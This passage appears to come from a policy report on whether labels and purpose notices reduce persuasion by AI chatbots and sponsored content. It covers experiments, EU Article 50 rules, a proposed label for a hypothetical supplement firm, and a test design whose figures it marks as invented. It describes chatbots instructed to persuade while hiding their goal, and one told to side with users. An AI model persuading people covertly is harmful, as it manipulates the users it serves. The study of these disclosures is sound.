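| Average shift towards the policy (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made no measurable difference. After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the groups with and without the label differed by 0.06 points, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The purpose notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

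Of the people who saw the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, so they had not overlooked it, but they already knew what it told them. Nearly 30% of people who saw no label also remembered one. Fewer people (79.1%) remembered the longer purpose notice, but it had a much larger effect. People who saw it became more aware that somebody was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in the arguments, and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also kept talking, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. These results fit Friestad and Wright's theory that people discount a message once they recognise it as persuasion.

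Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list several limits. The parts of the purpose notice were tested together, so the experiment cannot show which part worked. The order to conceal the goal may have mattered a great deal, because most people would be suspicious of a chatbot that had been told to hide something. A campaign that never gave such an order could truthfully leave that line out, and its notice might then have a smaller effect. The experiment also used only one model and one style of persuasion, on policies chosen because people had proved persuadable about them.

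Two other limits matter more for a rule that would apply everywhere. People may stop reading a purpose notice after seeing it many times, and companies might not write it honestly. The researchers copied out the chatbot's real instructions, but a company could describe its aim as "helping you understand sleep". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

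Even with an accurate notice that most people remembered, the chatbot still moved opinions by 6.3 points.

### "AI-generated" on articles and pictures

People who use a chatbot know it is an AI, but readers of an article often don't know how it was written, so an AI label might tell them something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that "an expert AI model" had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

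The messages moved support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed that by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by 1.0 point compared with the human label, and neither difference was significant. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. In the group with no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. The label therefore gave many readers new information, but they were persuaded just as much. This means that readers already knowing a message is from an AI does not fully explain why AI labels have so little effect. Readers of a well-argued message seem to care more about the argument than about who wrote it.

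The label described the model as an expert, and a plain "AI-generated" label might have impressed readers less. The AI label also moved older participants about 3 points less than the human one did.

A reader can think less of an article because an AI wrote it and still come away believing it. This may be why some earlier studies seem to conflict with the results of Gallegos and colleagues, who measured whether people changed their minds. The earlier studies asked people to rate the messages. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people disliked vaccine messages more when the label credited an AI than when it credited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and another in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written.

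In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-made images that fact-checkers had already found misleading. They compared process-based labels, which describe how someone made the content, with harm-based labels, which warn that it could mislead. In their first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. In the second, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The average person who saw that label believed the post less than about 63% of those who saw no label did.

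An AI label probably affects belief in a picture because the picture's value as evidence depends on its origin. A photograph of an arrest, unlike a generated image of one, is evidence that the arrest took place. The case for a policy rests on facts and reasoning, which are no better or worse when readers learn that a machine arranged them. Noctara's article is like the policy messages, because its trials are real whoever wrote the text.

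In the image experiments, the plain "AI-generated" label affected what people believed but hardly changed whether they said they would share the post. Every image was misleading, so the experiments did not test whether the labels would also make people doubt honest ones.

In another experiment, in 2024, researchers asked 433 people to rate the credibility of eight Chinese-language posts about food safety and health, half of them accurate and half based on rumours. Some posts carried a red notice that software had detected AI-generated content. On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false ones by about 0.7. People rated accurate posts about 0.8 points above false ones without the notice, but rated the two about the same with it.

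The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective and therefore trust a machine's factual-sounding claims more. But part of the effect may come from how they chose the posts. They had used a preliminary test to select only false posts that scored low and accurate ones that scored high, so the false posts had far more room to rise than to fall. A label that made people less sure of their judgement could have moved the scores of both kinds towards the middle. The sample of eight posts was also small. No other experiment described here found that an AI label helps false claims, and the safest reading is that its effect on health text is unpredictable.

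A warning that content may mislead is weak in a different way, because somebody has to examine the content first, as fact-checkers had done for every image in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has examined Noctara's article, and a platform that put "may mislead" on every unexamined page would teach readers to ignore the warning. Labelling only some pages is also risky because, as Wittenberg and colleagues point out, people may take unlabelled content for authentic. If only AI-written advertisements had to carry a label, Noctara could look more trustworthy by hiring a human copywriter.

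### Why "Sponsored" did less than a purpose notice

In the book-shopping experiment, "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some books reduced the chatbot's extra sales by only about a sixth, while the purpose notice reduced the chatbot's effect on opinions by about half.

Chance may account for part of the difference. The shopping study was too small to detect a modest effect, and its 95% interval runs from a slight increase in persuasion to a cut of just over a third. The interval for the purpose notice runs from a cut of about a third to one of about 70%, so the two barely overlap. If the labels had halved the chatbot's effect, the shopping study would very probably have detected it.

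Participants in the two studies also learned different things. A "Sponsored" label on a book applies only to that book, and buyers who wanted to allow for the sponsorship had to guess how it had affected the advice. The purpose notice in the political chat applied to everything the chatbot wrote and described the method, so participants could read the instructions.

The outcomes also differed. A sponsored book can still be a good read, so someone who knows about the payment may reasonably buy it anyway. An opinion about a policy is supposed to rest on the balance of evidence, so anyone who learns that a chatbot is presenting one side has a direct reason to discount what it wrote. Whether sleep supplements cause dependence is more like the policy question, although Noctara hopes the answer will lead to a purchase.

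None of this isolates the wording. A fair comparison would put both notices on the same chatbot, selling the same product.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission expects its rules to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" by helping people recognise AI, as it put it in *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), explains the duties that bear on persuasion:

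- Companies that provide chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes, or text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, must label them. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

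The penalty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

A late amendment delayed only part of this. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The duties to inform users and readers took effect in August as planned. In July the Commission approved the text of its guidelines on how to apply the article, but said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would take effect only once every translation was ready. By early November it had posted 23 language versions on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

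Companies designing labels can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code to show compliance, while other companies must show that their own measures are good enough. People must be able to recognise a label when they first see the content, without clicking on anything. The code offers three optional icons, one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that opens a second layer of information. A company could name the sponsor in that second layer, but few readers are likely to open it.

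The closest Article 50 comes to requiring that a sponsor be named is a passage in the guidelines on AI agents. Agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. An agent run by Noctara would therefore have to name Noctara, but would not have to disclose that its instructions are to reassure people about dependence.

Whether the newspaper article needs an AI label is less clear. The guidelines define "public interest" broadly, including public health and consumer safety, but they exclude product descriptions and take the publisher's purpose into account. Even if the article is covered, Noctara can avoid the label by having a competent employee review it properly, keeping a record of the review and accepting responsibility. A spelling check would not count. As Paul, Weiss describe it, the exemption requires competence but doesn't mention independence, so Noctara's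 own medical adviser could approve the article even though it omits the trial.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr find a better model in another EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires publishers to label political advertisements and name the sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose the audience, the people who see the advertisement must also learn the main criteria and reasoning behind the selection, which they could not work out from the advertisement itself. The regulation does not cover AI chatbots, and it would not apply to a company selling pills. It also does not require sponsors to state their aim, perhaps because the aim of a political advertisement is usually plain. A rule for pages that look like fact-checks would need to require both the sponsor and the purpose, because the aim of such pages is usually unclear.

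### What honest campaigns lose

A purpose notice does not distinguish true messages from false ones. Suppose a health service runs a chatbot that encourages vaccination with accurate facts, and Noctara runs one that plays down withdrawal symptoms. If the notice halves the effect of both chatbots, it better protects people from Noctara, but they also learn less from the health service.

The purpose notice may also hurt the sponsor's reputation. People who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. They also felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI label alone had no such effects, so an honest campaign has an incentive to use only that label.

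Long and colleagues found that people learned less from a health message when they were told at the start that AI had written it. But people who found out later that the source had used AI without saying so lost more trust in the source than people who were told at the start. A health agency therefore has to weigh a small but certain loss in learning if it discloses AI use against the risk of a larger loss of trust if it doesn't.

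The loss from a purpose notice may be smaller for a campaign that is open about its aims. Earlier research cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure changes little when people can already see that a message is meant to persuade, as they can with a vaccination campaign. A health service can also remove any instruction to hide its goal, which removes the most damaging line from the notice. It might write: "This is the health service's AI. It will encourage you to get vaccinated, and it will tell you about side effects." No experiment has tested such a notice, but it makes a promise that readers can check, which Noctara could not honestly make about its present article.

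Exempting public bodies would be a mistake. Some governments run imitation fact-checkers, and an exemption for official campaigns would cover them as well.

### A label for Noctara's page

The newspaper could replace "Presented by Noctara" with this:

> Advertisement. Noctara sells sleep supplements and made this page to persuade you that they do not cause dependence. Noctara chose the studies.

At 22 words it is long for a label, so each part has to earn its place.

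- **"Advertisement"** comes first because readers may get no further, and it is harder to misread than "sponsored content".
- **"Noctara"** gives readers a name to look up.
- **"sells sleep supplements"** explains the company's interest to readers who have never heard of it.
- **"made this page"** corrects the impression that the company only paid for a reporter's work. It is true whether an employee or an AI model wrote the draft, and it covers the headline and the verdict as well as the text.
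- **"to persuade you"** states the purpose. "To inform you" would be the company's preferred wording, and it would remove the reason for caution.
- **"that they do not cause dependence"** identifies the claim to be careful about. It also repeats that claim, and a hurried reader might remember nothing else. The notice in the chatbot experiment stated its position too, and persuasion still fell.
- **"Noctara chose the studies"** describes the method and hints that other studies may exist. The newspaper can print it without knowing about the missing trial. If it does know, it should insist on adding the trial to the article, since a label is a poor place for medical evidence.

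The label leaves out "AI-generated" because those words would probably do little to reduce belief in the article and might increase it. If Article 50 requires an AI label, the newspaper can add the EU icon separately. The label also leaves out "may mislead" because the newspaper would first have to establish that the page may mislead, and if it did, it should not publish the page.

This wording is based on a chatbot experiment in which people had to look at a card for ten seconds. Readers of a web page will give it less attention. A search listing or phone screen may only have room for "Advertisement by Noctara, which sells sleep supplements". The full version belongs in the body of the article beside the verdict, where an answer engine that discards everything above the headline will still extract it.

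If Noctara sponsors a chatbot instead, the notice could read: "You are chatting with Noctara's AI. Its instructions are to persuade you that sleep supplements do not cause dependence." The first sentence follows the EU guidelines on agents, and the second adds the purpose. The notice should link to the full instructions. The platform that hosts the chatbot, not Noctara, should write the notice from those instructions and update it whenever they change. Otherwise, Noctara could tell the chatbot to sell a subscription while the notice still describes a conversation about safety.

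## Testing whether a disclosure works

Nobody has tested the label proposed for Noctara's page, but a newspaper, platform or regulator could do so in a few weeks. The FTC ran a similar test in *Blurred Lines*, which compared original advertising labels with clearer ones and tracked people's eye movements on phones and desktop computers.

### Four versions of one page

A fuller test would randomly assign each participant to one of four versions:

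- **No label:** the article as it is, with nothing to show who paid.
- **Current label:** "Presented by Noctara", in its present size and position.
- **Proposed label:** the new wording, placed beside the verdict.
- **Openly promotional:** the same studies and conclusion on a page in Noctara's colours, headlined "Noctara answers: do our supplements cause dependence?"

The promotional version sets the target for a label because it shows what people believe when the source is hard to mistake. Suppose readers rate their belief in Noctara's conclusion at 68 out of 100 after the unlabelled article and 58 after the promotional version. A label that lowers belief to 62 has closed 60% of the gap. If the unlabelled and promotional versions get the same rating, readers are responding to the studies and not to the format, so a label won't help much and the article itself has to change.

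The FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a staff summary of a workshop, gives another reason to include the promotional page. Colin Campbell, a marketing researcher, reported that disclosures on Facebook posts helped people recognise advertising only when other features of the post also suggested it. In that study, "promoted by" plus the brand's name worked better than "advertisement", the word that opens Noctara's proposed label. Results for one format do not reliably apply to another, so the newspaper should test its own page.

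The unlabelled version cannot run on the live site because hiding the payment would break the rules on paid articles. Researchers can show it to paid volunteers on a copy of the site and tell them afterwards who wrote the article and which trial it leaves out.

### Four things to measure

The test should measure, in order, whether readers see the label, understand it, recognise the interest behind the content, and change what they believe or do. A team that measures only the last step will not know what to fix.

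People often misreport whether they have read something. In a study that Mariea Grubbs Hoy presented at the workshop, 80% of participants reported reading at least half of the risk information in an allergy drug advertisement, but eye-tracking showed that most had not. Eye-tracking a small subgroup is therefore worthwhile. The team can ask everyone else to pick the label out of a list, and use the answers of people who were shown no label to correct for false memories. If 60% of the labelled group and 30% of the unlabelled group choose the right label, then probably about 43% of the labelled group saw it, assuming that those who missed it choose it by mistake as often as the unlabelled group does.

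Clicks are even weaker evidence that people have read a disclosure. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave people a sheet about their privacy rights and payment, and everyone signed it. The sheet also invited them to initial a line if they wanted to hear about future paid studies. People were much more likely to initial it when they read the sheet at their desks than at the payment window. The signatures didn't show who had read the sheet, and clicks on a website's "I understand" button probably don't either.

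**Understanding.** Researchers can show people the label by itself and ask them to explain it in their own words. An American standard for safety symbols requires at least 85% of people to understand a symbol correctly, and no more than 5% to misread it in a critical way. That is a reasonable benchmark for disclosure labels too. For Noctara, the critical misreading would be thinking that a reporter wrote the article.

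"Who gains if readers believe this article, and how?" is a good question for testing whether readers recognise the interest behind it. The answer "A company paid for it" is incomplete, since the reader also needs to know that Noctara sells the pills.

**Belief and choice.** Participants can rate how likely they think dependence is, and say whether they would see a doctor before stopping the pills. A real choice is better evidence than a stated one. The economist Adair Morse gave payday-loan customers cash envelopes that showed either the annual percentage rate or the cost of the fees. Later borrowing fell only among customers whose envelopes showed the cost of the fees. In Noctara's case, participants could choose between a voucher for sleep supplements and one of equal value for something else.

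The questionnaire should ask about these steps in reverse order, starting with the choice and ending with the label. Asking about the label first would alert people who had missed it, and their later answers would no longer show the effect of the page alone.

Who takes part also matters. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that studies of AI labels disagree partly because many recruit volunteers from online panels, and it uses a random sample of British adults instead. Companies that test the packaging of over-the-counter medicines usually have to make sure that 20 to 30% of participants have low literacy. A test of Noctara's label should do the same and include people who take sleep supplements.

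### Why the test must include honest content

A label that made people disbelieve everything would look excellent in a test that contained only misleading pages. *Real Solutions for Fake News*, by Clayton, Blair and colleagues, illustrates this risk with warnings. In their May 2017 experiment, 2,994 Americans saw true and false political headlines, some after reading a general warning about misleading articles modelled on one used by Facebook. On a four-point scale, the warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. The difference between these two effects was not significant, so the warning may not have lowered belief in true headlines more, but there is no sign that it helped people tell true from false.

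Tags on individual headlines worked much better. A "Disputed" tag lowered belief in a false headline by 0.24 points and a "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34, with no measurable effect on belief in untagged headlines.

Small losses of belief in true content add up because most of what people read is true. If nine headlines in ten are true, then for every ten headlines the general warning removes 1.08 points of belief in the true ones (9 × 0.12) and 0.08 points of belief in the false one.

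A larger set of experiments in 2022 found similar side effects, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, and rated several claims. In the United States, five of the six interventions reduced belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a four-point scale, and four reduced belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. One of those four, a set of media-literacy tips on spotting partisan bias, did not measurably reduce belief in false claims. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

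These warnings were about falsehood, whereas Noctara's label is about payment, so its side effects may be smaller. But labels that describe only where content came from can also mislead people. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people in the EU and the United States judge 24 social media posts. Half the claims were true, and AI had made half the images for both the true and the false claims. With "AI-Generated" labels, people correctly rejected slightly more of the false claims with AI images (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). They also became less willing to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Many seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. A test using only false posts with AI images would have shown the improvement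 and missed both harmful effects.

Each participant in the Noctara test should therefore read three pages: Noctara's article, an accurate paid article from a different company presented in the same way (unlabelled, labelled or openly promotional), and an ordinary news report with no label. A label that lowers belief in the accurate paid article harms honest advertisers, and one that lowers belief in the news report harms journalism.

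### Why one exposure is not enough

A new label attracts attention partly because it is new. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that people who see similar AI disclaimers on many outputs, whatever the risk, start to treat them as background text. Changes in belief also fade. In the 2022 experiments, every effect in the United States had disappeared a week later.

A team could have participants visit the copy of the site ten times over two weeks, with different articles each time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which deals with people who use software recommendations, offers a useful way to analyse the results. It splits the effect of repeated exposure into two parts:

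total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

A test needs three groups to measure both a label's immediate effect and its habituation effect. One group sees the label on every visit, one sees it only on the tenth, and one never sees it. Both effects are measured on the tenth visit. The immediate effect is the second group's result minus the third's. The habituation effect is the first group's result minus the second's, which is negative if people have stopped paying attention.

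Running the groups at the same time is important. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to chatbot users, compared different weeks, so it could not separate the warnings' effect from changes in what people used the chatbots for.

Even a long test on readers doesn't measure how advertisers respond to a label. When hospitals and surgeons had to publish death rates for heart operations, doctors reported choosing healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up worse off. If one newspaper adopts a strict label, Noctara can take its article to a newspaper with a weaker one, so a regulator should also check where the advertisements go.

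### How many people the test needs

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of people per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The square of 1.96 + 0.842 is about 7.85.

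Detecting a rise in recognition from 10% to 20% requires about 197 people per version. The bracketed term is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, which gives 7.85 × 25.

Choices usually shift much less. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book when there were no labels and 55.5% when there were. For that difference, the bracket is 0.484 and the squared difference is 0.00325, so the test needs about 1,170 people per version. The sample is larger because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, and because percentages near 50% vary more by chance than percentages near 0 or 100%.

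A test with 197 people per version could therefore show that a label doubles recognition and still have little chance of detecting its effect on choices. The team should choose a sample size large enough for the question that requires the most participants. Four groups of 1,170 would require 4,680 people. Paying each of them for fifteen minutes at $12 an hour, the rate in one recent study of chatbot labels, would cost about $14,000 before recruitment fees.

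These figures assume the team names one main comparison in advance, such as the proposed label against the current one. Comparing the proposed label with all three other versions adds chances of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this raises 197 to 262 and 1,170 to about 1,560.

### Finding no effect and showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result, like that of the "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment, does not show that a label has no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a way to show that any effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter. They then test whether they can rule out effects that large or larger in either direction. For back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 9-millimetre difference on a 100-millimetre pain scale, which is roughly where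 patients start to feel "slightly better".

The 90% interval around the result has to lie inside the chosen margins. It is 90% rather than 95% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. In the chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the interval for the AI label's effect ran from −1.97 to 2.08 points, well inside the margins of ±3.7 points.

The "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment fail this test. The 90% interval for their effect runs from a fall of about 11 points to roughly zero. The effect is not statistically significant, but it has not been shown to be small either, because the interval extends beyond the 5-point margin.

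In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot less, but did not significantly change how right they felt or whether they meant to repair the relationship. The title's "not its influence" is a little too strong. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter, and only two of their six comparisons on these two outcomes clearly rule out a helpful effect of that size. The interval for the warning's effect on how right people felt extends to a helpful 0.19 standard deviations.

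Equivalence tests also need large samples. If about 60% of people choose the sponsor's product with or without a label, showing that the label changes this by less than 5 points takes about 1,645 people per version. In the formula, 1.645 and 1.282 replace 1.96 and 0.842, and the 5-point margin replaces the difference.

A company that wants to show its label has no side effects will prefer a wide margin. The 3.7-point margin in the chatbot experiment is 29% of the chatbot's effect on opinions, so a label could have removed a quarter of the persuasion and still counted as making no difference. The interval in that experiment was narrower than the margin, which makes the conclusion safer. A regulator should set the margin itself, or at least insist on seeing it before the test begins.

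### Signs of a failed disclosure

A disclosure that people remember but that doesn't change their beliefs is the failure most easily mistaken for success. In the chatbot experiment, nearly everyone remembered the AI label, but it made no difference. A company can truthfully report that 98% of users noticed its disclosure, so an auditor should also ask for the belief and choice results. Lower trust in the chatbot doesn't show that a disclosure works either, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people could trust an adviser less and still be swayed by it.

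If a label lowers belief in everything, that suggests it has made people suspicious without helping them judge. A test should therefore measure discernment, which is people's ability to tell true from false. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, discernment was slightly lower in the groups with labels.

A label can also disappear when people share or summarise the page. Some image tools store a record in the file of how they made the picture, but a screenshot removes it, and some platforms strip it when people share the image. To test this, the team can send the page through a messaging app, take a screenshot on a phone, look at its search listing, and ask several chatbots about the page many times, then calculate the share of results that still show who is behind it. The team can also ask some participants to describe the article in a message to a friend and count how many mention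 the sponsor.

### The test applied to Noctara's label

Suppose the newspaper runs the test with 1,200 people per version. **All the results below are invented.**

| Invented result | No label | "Presented by Noctara" | Proposed label | Openly promotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered a notice about who was behind the page | 8% | 20% | 61% | 85% |
| Explained the label correctly when shown it alone | – | 48% | 91% | – |
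| Knew that Noctara sells the pills and gains from the verdict | 3% | 5% | 33% | 79% |
| Belief that the pills cause no dependence (0–100) | 68 | 67 | 62 | 58 |
| Would ask a doctor before stopping | 42% | 42% | 45% | 51% |
| Belief in an accurate paid article (0–100) | 66 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Belief in an ordinary news report (0–100) | 71 | 71 | 70 | 70 |

Suppose individual belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the team decided beforehand that changes in belief of less than 3 points would not matter. The current label, "Presented by Noctara", lowers belief in Noctara's conclusion by 1 point, with a 90% interval from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.7. The whole interval is within 3 points of zero, so the newspaper has good evidence that the label has almost no effect on belief.

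The proposed label lowers belief by 5 points more than the current one (95% interval 3 to 7) and closes 60% of the gap between the unlabelled and promotional pages. Its wording passes the 85% benchmark. After correction for false memories, about 58% of readers saw the label. If 91% of them understood it, about 53% of readers should have recognised Noctara's interest, but only 33% did. Many readers apparently saw the label and could have explained it, but did not connect it with the verdict. Changing the wording again would probably help less than dropping "Fact check" from the headline.

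The result for asking a doctor is unclear. The proposed label's 3-point advantage over the current one has a 95% interval from −1 to 7, so the true difference could be zero or large enough to matter. Settling this would take a test with about 4,300 people per version. The newspaper does not need to pay for one, because the promotional page raised the figure by 9 points, far more than chance would explain.

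Belief in the news report hardly changed, so the label did not damage trust in the newspaper's own journalism. The company behind the accurate paid article lost 3 points with the proposed label and 5 on the promotional page. Both formats therefore hurt an honest advertiser, though less than they hurt Noctara.

In a follow-up with 700 people per group, 4% of people who never saw a label recognised Noctara's interest, compared with 33% of those who saw the proposed label for the first time on their tenth visit and 25% of those who had seen such labels on every visit. The label's immediate effect was therefore 29 points, which habituation reduced to 21. The team also asked chatbots about dependence. Among answers that used the page, 6 of 60 named Noctara as its sponsor when the current label was above the headline, and 38 of 60 did when the proposed label was beside the verdict.

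Given these figures, the newspaper should replace its current label at once and print Noctara's next article as an openly promotional page. It should repeat the chatbot check every few months, because chatbot companies change how their products retrieve and summarise pages.
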